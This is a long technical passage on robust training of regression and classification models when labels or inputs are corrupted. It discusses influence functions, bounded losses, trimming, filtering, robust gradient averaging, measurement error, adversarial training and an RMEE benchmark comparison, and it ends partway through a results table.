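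The least-squares fit is a bad starting point here because its slope of 0.0114 is inside the dip. Larger steps don't help either. Gradient descent on the average loss with a step size of 0.01 would move the slope from 0.0114 to about −0.49, where the total loss is flat. With the wrong output, the least-squares slope is 7.43, where the total loss is also flat.

### Leverage, breakdown points and influence functions

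In least squares, an example's leverage is defined as how much its fitted value moves when its recorded output moves by 1. For a line through the origin, this is the example's x² divided by the sum of x² over all examples. The point (5, 5) has a leverage of 25/385, or 0.065. Once its input becomes 500, its leverage is 0.9986, and the line passes close to the point almost regardless of its output.

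High leverage isn't harmful in itself. The point (500, 500) would have the same leverage as (500, 5), but it agrees with the other nine points, so statisticians call it a good leverage point. If the outputs contain small random errors of similar size, including it makes the standard error of the least-squares slope about 25 times smaller. The point (500, 5) is a bad leverage point. Because the two have the same input, a method that gives less weight to distant inputs without checking their outputs gives less weight to both.

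The breakdown point is the smallest share of examples that someone would have to corrupt to make the fit arbitrarily bad, for instance by sending the slope to infinity or to zero. For least squares on ten points, it is one in ten, whether the wrong number is an input or an output. For absolute error, any three wrong outputs leave the slope at exactly 1, and it takes four, at inputs 7 to 10, to make the fit arbitrarily bad. But a single wrong input can bring the slope arbitrarily close to zero, so absolute error has a high breakdown point only if the inputs are reliable.

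The influence function measures how fast the fit changes when one adds a very small share of one kind of example. For a model that minimises an average loss, the influence of an example is minus the gradient of its loss at the clean fit, divided by the average curvature of the loss over the clean data. (With several weights, the curvature is a matrix, and dividing means multiplying by its inverse.) The gradient contains the input as a factor, so limiting the loss's slope limits the influence of wrong outputs but not necessarily that of wrong inputs.

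### Density power divergence in logistic regression

In linear regression, people usually associate outliers with coefficients that become far too large. In logistic regression trained with cross-entropy, however, outliers shrink the coefficients towards zero, which Chi and Scott (2018) call implosion in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*. They cite a result by Croux and colleagues that, with p input variables, 2p suitable outliers can bring the coefficients arbitrarily close to zero.

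Implosion can also hide which variables matter. Chi and Scott simulated data with one relevant variable and 999 irrelevant ones, and fitted a model with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. When they added 5 or 10 outliers to the examples labelled 0, the relevant variable's weight quickly became hard to distinguish from the noise. With their own loss, squared error on probabilities, the outliers made little difference.

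Squared error on probabilities belongs to a family called the density power divergence. In *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) use this family to test hypotheses about logistic regression coefficients. They report that contamination makes the standard test break down, while the error rates of their test stay stable.

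The family is the S-divergence loss with λ = 0, which leaves one setting, β. As β approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and minimising it is what statisticians call maximum likelihood. At β = 1 it is squared error. If π is the predicted probability of infection and the label is 0 or 1, an example's gradient is, up to a constant,

(π^β·(1 − π) + π·(1 − π)^β) × (π − label) × input.

The first bracket equals 1 for cross-entropy. When β is above 0, the bracket falls towards zero as π approaches 0 or 1, so training gives less weight to examples with very confident predictions, whether right or wrong.

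Chi and Scott argue from this that extreme inputs contribute very little to the fit, because their predicted probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1, where the bracket is tiny. The argument works with a single reading. Suppose w = 1 and the clinic's record of −20 is marked "infected". The model gives infection a probability of about 2 in a billion. The record's gradient has a size of 20 under cross-entropy and less than one ten-millionth under squared error. As a reading grows in size, the bracket shrinks exponentially while the last factor grows only in proportion to the reading, so the influence of any reading is limited.

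### An input at right angles to the weights

With two readings, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and an extreme input no longer has to have an extreme score. Any input at right angles to the weights has a score of zero, whatever its length. For these inputs, π = 0.5 and the gradient's size is 0.5^(β+1) times the input's length, which is half the length for cross-entropy and a quarter for squared error. Both grow without limit as the input gets longer, so neither loss has an influence function bounded in the inputs. Adding an intercept doesn't change this, because the inputs with a score of zero still form an infinite line, the boundary between the two predicted classes.

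An unbounded influence function describes only the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad examples. To measure the effect of a single bad example, we have to refit the model.

In this example, 100 patients each have two readings of 1 or −1, with 25 patients for each of the four combinations. Whatever the second reading is, 80% of patients have an infection if the first reading is 1, and 20% do if it is −1. With no intercept, cross-entropy and squared error both give w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ = 0. We then add one patient marked "infected" with readings of 0 and L, an input at right angles to the weights. The table compares the w₂ that the influence function predicts with the w₂ after refitting.

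| L | Cross-entropy, predicted | Cross-entropy, refitted | Squared error, predicted | Squared error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.049 | 4.8 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.009 | 48 | 0.006 |

Squared error, the supposedly robust loss, has the larger predicted change in every row. It halves the new patient's gradient, but it also reduces the curvature from the clean patients by about two thirds, because their probabilities are 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 0.5.

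After refitting, the harm is small under both losses, and beyond a certain point it falls as the input gets longer. A small rise in w₂ raises the new patient's score by L times as much, so the model soon gives the recorded label a high probability and the patient's pull disappears. At L = 1,000, a w₂ of 0.009 is enough under cross-entropy. The largest change, about 0.13, occurs when L is near 10, and it doesn't change the predicted class of any of the 100 clean patients.

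The influence function can also greatly understate the harm a bad record can do. Suppose the extra patient has readings of −1,000 and 0 and is still marked "infected", which contradicts the clean data. At the clean fit, the model gives this label a probability of about e^(−1,386), so the record's influence under squared error is practically zero. Training that starts at the clean fit stays there.

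But logistic regression often starts with all weights at zero. Every patient then has a predicted probability of 0.5, and the extra patient's gradient is about 17 times the combined gradient of the 100 clean patients. With small enough steps, training settles at w₁ = −0.002, which has the wrong sign, so the model misclassifies 80% of the clean patients. Cross-entropy gives the same result wherever training starts, with w₁ at about −0.003. Squared error still has its lowest total at w₁ near 1.39, but training from zero doesn't reach that minimum, and the capped absolute error has the same problem.

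So under the same loss, a record can have a huge influence but almost no final effect, or no influence and still a disastrous effect. How easily the model can fit the bad record matters more here than how far that record is from the others.

### Whether a corruption changes the loss or the model

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, describe the difference between wrong labels and wrong inputs more generally. They treat a learning problem as a loss, a data distribution and a hypothesis class (the set of models that training can choose from). They mostly study corruptions of the data, which they describe with a rule that gives, for each true input-label pair, the probability of recording each possible pair.

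Corruptions differ in what they change and in what the change depends on. Class-dependent label noise changes the label and depends only on the true label. An adversarial perturbation changes the input and depends on both the input and the label. In criminal justice, for example, researchers want to predict who will reoffend but know only whom the police rearrest. If the police miss more reoffenders in one racial group than in another, the label noise depends on the input.

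The central result is that, for a bounded loss, a model's average loss on corrupted data always equals the average of some altered quantity on clean data. In Iacovissi and colleagues' summary, label corruption alters only the loss, while input corruption also alters the hypothesis class.

If a clerk flips 10% of labels at random, the expected loss for an infected patient is 0.9 times the loss for "infected" plus 0.1 times the loss for "healthy". This is a different loss, but it still depends on the model only through its prediction at the patient's true reading. If the flip rate varies with the reading, the new loss must also take the reading as an input, but the available models remain the same.

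Suppose the labels are right but a faulty meter randomly adds or subtracts 1 from each reading, with equal probability. The expected loss for a patient whose correct reading is x is then the average of the losses at x + 1 and x − 1. Two models can make the same prediction at x but different predictions at x + 1, so no function of the prediction at x can reproduce this average, and changing the loss alone is not enough to correct for the meter's errors.

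The second half of the summary is slightly imprecise, though. With MAE, the average loss at x + 1 and x − 1 equals the MAE of a blurred model, whose probability at x is the average of the original model's probabilities at those two readings, so the hypothesis class changes and the loss doesn't. Most other losses don't allow this separation. In their theorem, Iacovissi and colleagues claim only that the combination of loss and model changes, and they acknowledge that it generally can't be split into a new loss and a new hypothesis class.

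This affects how one can repair the damage. Someone who knows the label noise rates can correct the loss. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss for the other label. Averaged over the flips, this equals the clean loss exactly. (It can be negative for a single example, which may cause trouble in training.)

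When inputs are wrong, a corrected loss has to average the model's loss over all the true inputs that could have led to the recorded one. Computing that average requires the model's predictions at many inputs. It also requires knowing how common those inputs are in clean data, which people with corrupted inputs often don't know.

These results describe averages over a whole population, assume that the corruption is known, and exclude cross-entropy unless something keeps its probabilities away from zero. They also don't measure how much harm a corruption does. Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that more complex corruptions are more detrimental, but their theorems rank corruptions only by structure. A complex corruption that affects few records could easily do less damage than simple label noise that affects many.

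### The two guarantees for rSDNet

For their S-divergence loss, Jana and Ghosh prove one result about wrong labels and a separate one about wrong inputs.

The label result is for uniform noise. The S-divergence loss isn't symmetric, so the best model for the noisy labels may not be the best one for clean labels. However, its clean risk can exceed the lowest possible clean risk by at most

η/(K − 1 − Kη) × (1/A)·(K − K^(1−β) + ((1+β)/B)·|1 − K^(1−B)|),

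where K is the number of classes, η is the noise rate, which must be below (K − 1)/K, and A and B are the combinations of β and λ in the loss's definition.

With ten classes, 40% noise, β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, the limit is 0.83. A perfect model has a loss of 0, and one that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.24. If a perfect model is available, the guarantee rules out a useless result but allows a mediocre one. Above about 62% noise, the limit exceeds 2.24, so it no longer rules out a model that has learned nothing. The limit grows to infinity as the loss approaches cross-entropy, so this argument gives no guarantee for cross-entropy.

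The input result is an influence function. Jana and Ghosh add a vanishing share of one unusual input to the population and let the labels at that input follow the true rule. The influence then depends on that input through

Σ uⱼ × (gradient of pⱼ with respect to the parameters), where uⱼ = pⱼ^β − (pⱼ*)^A · pⱼ^(B−1).

Here pⱼ is the model's probability for class j and pⱼ* is the true one. The weights uⱼ are unbounded when B is below 1, as it is in most of the range Jana and Ghosh recommend, because pⱼ^(B−1) grows without limit as pⱼ approaches 0. Jana and Ghosh describe the weights as bounded, but their conclusion still holds because the gradient of pⱼ contains a factor of pⱼ that cancels this growth. The influence is bounded as long as the gradients of the network's raw scores are bounded.

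Whether that condition holds depends on the network. Jana and Ghosh compare three small models with a single input variable. In the model with no hidden layer and the one with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged, the gradients grow in proportion to the input. They stay bounded in the model with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. This protection doesn't extend to models with several input variables. If an input is at right angles to a tanh unit's weights, the unit's output stays away from its limits, and the gradient for those weights grows with the input's length.

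For suitable settings of β and λ, the influence that Jana and Ghosh calculated stayed bounded in all three models. This is weaker evidence for the loss than it seems. In the model with no hidden layer, cross-entropy also has bounded influence, because the model's probabilities and the true ones both approach 0 or 1 at extreme inputs. And if a model already matches the true probabilities, adding inputs whose labels follow those probabilities has zero influence under both losses.

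The label guarantee limits how much risk rises even when a substantial share of labels are wrong, whereas the input guarantee limits only how fast the parameters begin to change when a vanishingly small share of inputs are odd. The patients at right angles and at −1,000 show that this rate can be a poor guide to the final model.

The input guarantee also doesn't cover records such as (500, 5), where the output belongs to a different input. Iacovissi and colleagues call this attribute noise. Jana and Ghosh analyse something closer to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs alone. The guarantee therefore omits extreme inputs with contradictory labels, where the S-divergence loss differs most clearly from cross-entropy. When the input is a single reading, such a record has unlimited influence under cross-entropy and very little under the S-divergence loss.

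### Deep networks

The factorisation also applies to deep networks, by the chain rule. An example's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's scores, multiplied by the gradient of those scores with respect to the parameters. The loss directly controls only the first part. The second part contains the raw input for weights in the first layer, and the features that the earlier layers compute for weights in the last layer. An unusual input therefore has high leverage in the last layer only if its features are unusual too.

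A wrong label leaves the second part of the gradient unchanged at any given set of parameters, and training methods can use this. Some robust methods analyse the matrix of all the examples' gradients, which takes too much computation for large networks. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021) avoids that calculation by using the structure the gradient has when only the labels, or the target values in regression, are wrong, so the saving depends on the inputs being right.

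Bad leverage may be less of a problem for images than for other data. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the Euclidean norm of a 784-pixel image can't exceed 28. Sensor readings and sums of money have no such limit unless someone clips them before training.

When there are many input variables, inputs are normally nearly at right angles to the model's weights. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the weights is typically about 1/28. An input error in a random direction therefore changes the score much less than its size suggests, and a loss that depends on the input only through the score may not downweight the corrupted example by much.

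The influence function is harder to use for a deep network, which often has more parameters than the data can determine. Different changes to the parameters can then have the same effect on the network's predictions, so the influence on the parameters is not unique. Jana and Ghosh show that the unusual input still enters the formula in the same way, so they can determine when the influence is bounded. But the formula assumes that training finds the model with the lowest risk. They leave the convergence of training and robustness to attacks in deep networks to future work.

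## Training objectives for corrupted inputs

No loss can limit the size of an input, so most remedies for corrupted inputs change something other than the loss. For gross outliers, they change which examples are used to fit the model or how training averages the gradients.

### Weights based on distance

Chi and Scott distinguish robust methods for logistic regression that give less weight to extreme inputs from those that give less weight to extreme predicted probabilities. The bounded losses do the second. To do the first:

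1. Estimate the centre and spread of the inputs.
2. Measure how far each input lies from the centre, in units of that spread.
3. Multiply each example's loss by a weight that shrinks with distance, or that drops from 1 to 0 at a cutoff.
4. Train as usual.

The first step needs estimates that outliers can't distort. If (5, 5) is mistyped as (500, 5) in the earlier example of ten points on a line, the inputs have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 156, so the wrong input lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Typing 5,000,000 instead of 500 would hardly change that figure, because no number in a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that rejects inputs more than three standard deviations from the mean would therefore never catch the error. The median input, however, is 6.5, and the median distance from it is 3, so 500 is about 165 times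 that distance from the median. Once the wrong point has a weight of zero, even least squares gives a slope of 1.

With several inputs, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between them. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly ordinary, but the combination is unusual.

Because the weights depend only on the inputs, they don't bias the fit when the model is right. Among the remaining patients with any given reading, the share with an infection is the same as before. If a straight line only approximates the true relationship, though, the fit will be worst where the weights are smallest. The weights also discard good leverage points such as (500, 500), which carry much of the information about the slope.

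Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019) compared weighted and unweighted versions of four losses in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*. They simulated examples with 40 to 120 inputs, only five of which affected the label, and used penalties that set the model's weights on unhelpful inputs to zero. They added outliers whose inputs had a variance of 20 in every dimension instead of 1, and gave each outlier the label that was less likely under the true model. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities on clean test data, for 300 training examples with 40 inputs and the MCP penalty. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of about 0.11.

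| Loss | 5% outliers, unweighted | 5% outliers, weighted | 10% outliers, unweighted | 10% outliers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Density power divergence (β = 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Cross-entropy that levels off above 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.005 |

For these outliers, the input weights matter much more than the choice of loss. Without weights, the bounded losses clearly beat ordinary cross-entropy, which at 10% outliers does about as badly as a model that ignores the inputs. With weights, all four losses do well, and cross-entropy is marginally the best.

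These outliers were easy to find because, with 40 inputs, a clean example typically lies about 6 units from the centre and an outlier about 28. Bianco and colleagues also tried tight clusters of outliers, all labelled 0, at various distances from the clean data. The weighted estimators did worst when the cluster was fairly close, because the cutoff missed it, and recovered as the cluster moved farther away.

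How one tunes the penalty can undo all of this. Cross-validation chooses the penalty's strength by measuring the loss on held-out examples, some of which are outliers too. Bianco and colleagues tested the weighted version of the last loss in the table on 300 examples with 80 inputs each, where one such cluster made up 5% of the data. The error was 0.105 when they tuned the penalty by ordinary cross-validation and 0.009 when they used the same weighted, bounded loss for the cross-validation. On clean data, the two procedures gave almost the same result.

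### Trimming the worst-fitted examples

Trimming discards examples based on how poorly the model fits them rather than where their inputs lie. The classical version, least trimmed squares, chooses a line and a fixed-size subset of examples to minimize the sum of squared errors on that subset. Checking every subset would take too long, so in practice one fits all the examples, sets aside the m with the largest errors, refits to the rest, and repeats until the subset stops changing. The truncated losses for label noise similarly drop examples whose labels have low probability under the model.

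When an output is wrong, trimming can remove the bad point after the first fit. The least-squares line fitted to the data with (5, 500) has a slope of 7.43. Its error is 463 at the bad point and at most 65 at any other point, so trimming the point with the largest error leaves the nine good ones.

Trimming fails when the bad point is (500, 5). The least-squares line has a slope of 0.0114 and misses the bad point by only 0.7, but (10, 10) by 9.9. Trimming therefore discards (10, 10) and refits, giving a slope of 0.0110. The point (10, 10) still has the largest error, so trimming stops. The objective was fine, since keeping the nine good points would have given a total error of zero, but the search didn't find that solution.

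TORRENT, an algorithm of this kind, provably recovers the right line when only the outputs are wrong and the inputs are well behaved. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) tested it with 10% of examples wrong in both input and output, and its error grew with the number of input variables.

An advantage of trimming over distance weights is that it keeps good leverage points. The point (500, 500) lies on the line, so its error is small and it stays in the fit. But the user has to choose m. If m is too small, bad examples remain, and if it is too large, trimming discards the clean examples with the most noise.

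### Filtering before a Huber fit

Huber loss protects against corrupted outputs but not corrupted inputs. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) shows that Huber loss can handle both if a filter cleans the inputs first. The procedure has three steps.

1. Pair up the examples and replace each pair with its difference, divided by √2. This makes the noise in the outputs symmetric.
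2. Find the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variance there is much larger than it should be, remove some examples at random, favouring those that lie far out in that direction. Repeat until no direction has too much variance.
3. Fit a linear model to the remaining examples with Huber loss.

The second step can find outliers that distance weights miss. Suppose each example has 784 independent inputs with a variance of 1, so a typical example lies 28 units from the centre. If an error shifts 10% of the examples by 5 units in the same direction, those examples typically lie 28.4 units from the centre, well within the normal range. But the average squared value in that direction rises from 1 to 3.5, which is easy to see with enough data even though no single example looks odd.

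Some bad examples may survive the filter, but together they can no longer increase the spread of the inputs much in any direction. The gradient has two factors, the slope of the loss and the input. Huber loss limits the slope, and the filter limits the effect of the inputs.

The guarantee covers an adversary who sees the whole data set and replaces any share ε of the examples, inputs and outputs alike. With p inputs and n pairs, the distance between the fitted and true weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

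γ × (√(p·log p/n) + ε^(1−1/k) + a term for the chance of failure),

where γ is the threshold of the Huber loss, which has to match the scale of the noise, and k, which is at least 4, is the number of moments of the clean inputs that are under control. The first term vanishes as the data grow, but the second doesn't. With k = 4 and 1% of examples replaced, it is about 0.03.

This result is strong, but it holds only under several conditions. The clean inputs must have a mean of zero and a known covariance, and the noise must be independent of them. The user must know an upper limit on ε, and ε must be small. The covariance of the clean inputs is hard to know when the inputs are corrupted. If it is known only roughly, the second term becomes √ε, or 0.1 in the same example. Pensia and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better than this without roughly p² examples,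 or about a million for 1,000 inputs.

Filtering also provably makes least trimmed squares robust to corrupted inputs, but with a weaker bound. If the first four moments of the noise are bounded, the term in ε is ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% contamination (ε = 0.01). Trimming may really be that much worse, or the proof may be too loose.

The filter doesn't use the outputs, so it too can remove good leverage points. Pensia and colleagues show that if the outputs at the strange inputs still follow the true line, the bound doesn't depend on ε. The strange inputs then do no harm, but the filter may still discard the information they could have added. A cluster of distant inputs might come from a faulty sensor or from a second hospital. Pensia and colleagues quote Peter Huber's view that when a data set contains a sizable minority group, the statistician should disentangle it from the rest instead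 of suppressing it.

### Robust averages of gradients

Prasad and colleagues keep the ordinary loss but replace the average gradient in gradient descent with a robust estimate of it.

In the clinic example, the record of −20 makes the mean of the four contributions to the slope +2, so the first step moves w to −2. The median of the contributions is −0.5, which would move w to 0.5 instead. A robust average such as the median can prevent the bad step when a bounded loss can't, because it compares whole gradients, which already include the input as a factor.

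A model with many parameters needs something better than a separate median for each one, because small errors in every parameter can add up to a large one. At each training step, Prasad and colleagues' algorithm does the following:

1. Compute every example's gradient and discard the most extreme ones.
2. Find the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, and split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half.
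3. In the low-variance half, take the ordinary mean. Bad examples can't shift the mean much there without also raising the variance.
4. Repeat the procedure within the high-variance half until a single direction is left.

For logistic regression with plenty of data, the learned weights are within a constant times √(ε·log p) of the true weights. Raising the number of inputs, p, from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this bound by only 1.4. The proof requires well-behaved clean inputs, a limit on the size of the weights, and an ε below some fixed threshold. In the paper's linear regression experiments, training never left its starting point when ε was high enough.

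The algorithm requires a value for ε. Prasad and colleagues suggest training a model for each of several guesses and comparing the models in pairs on held-out data. In their tests, this worked about as well as using the true value.

The method's main drawback is that every step requires computing a separate gradient for each example and analyzing how the gradients vary together. For a network with a million parameters, the full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, so the method suits models with at most a few thousand parameters. It also tends to discard good leverage points, because an input far from the rest magnifies even an ordinary error in the output into a large gradient.

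#### When labels and inputs are wrong together

Prasad and colleagues also tested their method on classification. The clean examples had normally distributed inputs, and a flat boundary separated the two classes perfectly. To make outliers, they flipped the labels of one class and multiplied the corresponding inputs by p², where p is the number of input variables. They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression and a linear support vector machine by measuring error on clean test data.

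As the number of inputs grew, logistic regression's error rate approached 100%, and the support vector machine got about half the examples wrong. The robust gradient method's error grew only in proportion to the contamination rate.

An error rate near 100% means that the model learned the boundary but reversed the two sides. With 10 inputs, each outlier is about 100 times as long as a clean input, so when outliers make up 10% of the data, their combined pull on the weights at the start of training is roughly 11 times that of the clean examples. A model with very small, reversed weights fits the outliers well and loses little on the clean examples, whose predicted probabilities stay near 0.5. It still misclassifies the clean examples because their probabilities fall just on the wrong side of 0.5, such as 0.49 instead of 0.51.

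The experiment shows how badly an unbounded loss can fail, but every outlier had both a flipped label and stretched inputs, so their effects can't be separated. Prasad and colleagues also didn't test a bounded loss or input weights, either of which might have done well against outliers this extreme. Another of their experiments, which reconstructs photographs of faces from partly covered ones, is sometimes relevant to images but doesn't test corrupted inputs, because the covered pixels are the regression's outputs and its inputs are clean.

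### Small measurement errors

When every input is slightly wrong, the errors bias the fit in a predictable direction, and there are no outliers to remove.

Suppose the true reading t has a variance of 1 and the outcome is y = t plus some noise, so the true slope is 1. The meter records x = t + u, where u is an independent error that also has a variance of 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The error u has nothing to do with y, so the covariance is still 1. But the variance of x is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1/2. In general, least squares multiplies the true slope by

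signal variance / (signal variance + error variance).

An input error with a tenth of the signal's variance shrinks the fitted slope by about 9%. More data doesn't help, because the slope would be just as shrunken if it were fitted to the whole population.

A robust loss doesn't help either. If the true reading, the error and the noise are all normally distributed, the recorded pairs have exactly the same distribution as pairs a perfect meter would record if the true slope were 1/2 and the outcomes were noisier. No method that uses only these pairs can tell the two situations apart. The outcomes for any recorded x are spread symmetrically around x/2, so squared error, absolute error, Huber loss and C-Loss are all lowest on average at a slope of 1/2. With other distributions, different losses can give different slopes, but there is no general reason for any of them to be 1.

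Outside information about the error does help. If the clinic measures some patients twice, the covariance between the two readings estimates the signal variance, because the two errors are independent. Here the covariance is 1 and the total variance is 2, so the clinic should divide its slope by 1/2. This also doubles the slope's standard error.

One can build the same correction into the training objective. For a slope w, the average squared error on the recorded data is

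(1 − w)² + w² + the noise variance.

The first term is the loss a perfect meter would give, and the meter's error adds w², a penalty on the weight. Someone who knows the error variance can remove this penalty by minimising (y − wx)² − w². This objective isn't a loss on residuals alone, because it also depends directly on w.

When a model has several inputs, measurement error in one can also bias the slopes of the others. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first affects the outcome, with a slope of 1. If the first is measured with an error variance of 1, least squares gives it a slope of 0.43 and gives the second a slope of 0.29, because the second partly substitutes for the information lost to measurement error.

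In two cases, the slope needs no correction. If the clinic only wants to predict outcomes for future patients measured with the same meter, 1/2 is the best slope, since a high reading is partly luck. The slope is also unbiased if the true value instead scatters around the recorded one, as when a technician sets an oven to 200 degrees and records that setting while the actual temperature varies around it.

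### Changes at test time

When someone alters the inputs only after training, one can work out the worst case exactly if the model is linear. Write s = 1 for the label "infected" and s = −1 for "healthy". The margin is s times the score, w·x, and is positive when the model is right. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose an attacker can change each component of the input by at most r. To do the most harm, the attacker shifts every component by the full r in the direction that lowers the margin. Shifting component j lowers it by r·|wⱼ|, so the worst-case loss is

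ln(1 + e^(−margin + r·Σ|wⱼ|)).

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, the length of w replaces the sum.

For a 784-pixel image and a model whose weights all have magnitude 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.9, enough to reduce the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.27. If the signs of the changes are random, the margin typically moves by only 0.14.

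Training on the worst-case loss therefore favours small weights. With the unhinged loss, or with absolute error in regression, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average loss plus r·Σ|wⱼ|, the same penalty that the lasso uses to select variables. With cross-entropy, the penalty ranges from almost nothing for examples that the model confidently gets right to almost r·Σ|wⱼ| for badly misclassified ones.

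As the margin becomes very negative, the worst-case cross-entropy still grows without limit and at the same rate as before, so a bad training example keeps its influence on the fit. In the clinic example with the record of −20, ordinary training settles at w = −0.11. Training against changes of up to 0.5 in each reading adds a penalty that shrinks the weight slightly, to −0.09, but the sign is still wrong.

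#### Adversarial training and data augmentation

Adversarial training applies the same idea to deep networks, where no formula gives the worst change. Each training step first searches for a small change to each input that raises its loss, then updates the parameters using the changed inputs. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case in one step, but a deep network needs a longer search, such as projected gradient descent. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

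For small changes, adversarial training roughly adds to the loss r times the sum of its absolute slopes with respect to each input component. In a linear model, those slopes are proportional to the weights. In a deep network, they also depend on the input, so an ordinary penalty on the parameters can't replace adversarial training.

Adversarial training was still the standard defence in 2026, but it protects mainly against the kind and size of input change used in training, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The choice of loss doesn't remove these limits.

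Data augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training and is much more common. It adds altered copies of the training inputs, such as cropped, blurred or noisy images, and keeps their labels. This prepares a model for typical changes to its inputs rather than the worst ones. In linear regression with squared error, adding independent noise of variance v to each input component raises the average loss by v·Σwⱼ², which is the penalty that ridge regression uses to keep the weights wⱼ small. With cross-entropy, small noise adds a similar penalty, which is largest for the examples with the least certain predictions.

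The faulty meter's errors added the same penalty. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to a perfect meter's readings would halve the slope, just as those errors did. Adding that noise to the faulty meter's readings would raise the variance of the inputs to 3 and reduce the slope to 1/3. That slope is right only if future inputs are as noisy as the augmented ones. It is too small for new readings from the faulty meter, and even further from the true slope of 1.

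## What happens when the same losses face both kinds of corruption

If wrong labels and wrong inputs damage a model in different ways, a loss that is robust to one may not be robust to the other. To test this, researchers have to keep the model, datasets and losses the same and change only the corruption. Li and colleagues did this while testing their own loss, restricted minimum error entropy (RMEE).

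### The RMEE objective

With labels of 0 and 1, an example's error e is its label minus the predicted probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. Minimum error entropy, an older criterion that works well in regression, makes the errors as concentrated as possible but doesn't control where they concentrate. In classification, it can therefore favour a useless model. For example, a model that confidently predicts "healthy" for everyone has errors near 0 for the healthy patients and near 1 for the infected ones, and these two tight clusters have low entropy.

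RMEE fixes the places where errors may gather. Most should be near 0, and the rest near 1 or −1, which is where mislabelled examples end up if the model predicts their true labels. Training maximises the average over all examples of

a·k(e) + b·k(e − 1) + c·k(e + 1), where k(x) = exp(−x²/(2σ²)).

Here a, b and c are the expected shares of errors near 0, 1 and −1. If a = 1 and the other two are 0, maximising this average is the same as minimising C-Loss.

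Nobody knows the three shares in advance, so Li and colleagues train once with C-Loss, count how many errors are above 0.5 and how many are below −0.5, and train again with the resulting shares. If outliers have distorted the first model, the shares will be wrong too.

Suppose the shares are 90%, 4% and 6%, with σ = 0.3, and the model gives an infected patient a probability of 0.1, so the error is 0.9. The first term pulls this error towards 0 with a strength of 0.100, and the second pulls it towards 1 with a strength of 0.042. The net pull towards the recorded label is therefore about 42% weaker than with the first term alone. With σ = 0.2, the net pull reverses, and training moves the prediction further from the recorded label, as Blurry loss does.

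### Five losses on ten small datasets

Li and colleagues compared RMEE with cross-entropy, squared error on probabilities, C-Loss and QMEE, a faster version of minimum error entropy that takes the gathering points from the data. They used ten two-class datasets with 150 to 699 examples each. The model was an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output weights.

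The input-corruption experiments replaced 20% or 40% of the training inputs with gross outliers at six levels of variance up to 1,000, giving 12 conditions per dataset. The label-corruption experiments flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in one class or the other, giving six. Each condition was repeated 100 times and always tested on clean data.

The table shows test accuracy, in percent, on one of the datasets, which records 690 Australian credit applications. The replacement inputs in the last column have a variance of 1,000.

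| Loss | No corruption | 30% of the smaller class mislabelled | 40% of inputs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.3 | 78.4 | 60.6 |
| Squared error | 85.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| C-Loss | 86.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| QMEE | 85.2 | 76.5 | 65.3 |
| RMEE | 86.9 | 77.3 | 77.8 |

With the wrong labels, cross-entropy is the most accurate loss and C-Loss is the least accurate. With the wrong inputs, C-Loss is nearly the best and cross-entropy is the worst, barely beating the 55.5% accuracy of always predicting the larger class. C-Loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in all 12 of this dataset's conditions with replaced inputs and less accurate in all six with flipped labels.

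Li and colleagues suggest that RMEE is weaker against wrong labels because a mislabelled applicant still looks like the other applicants. The error may then be moderate instead of close to 1 or −1, and the three gathering points no longer describe the errors well. They propose different target distributions for the two kinds of corruption.

The published tables give averages but no spreads, so the 1.1-point gap between cross-entropy and RMEE in the middle column is hard to judge. With 230 test applicants, chance alone would give a single run's accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the average of 100 independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gap is probably not due to chance alone, but all 100 runs reuse the same 690 applications, so it is weak evidence about other applicants.

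#### How typical the credit data are

The next table covers all ten datasets. The first two columns of numbers show in how many conditions each loss was the most accurate. The last two show its mean accuracy in the harshest conditions. The replaced inputs again have a variance of 1,000, and the label results are averaged over both classes.

| Loss | Wins, inputs replaced (of 120) | Wins, labels flipped (of 60) | Mean, 40% of inputs replaced | Mean, 30% of one class flipped |
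|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12 | 12 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
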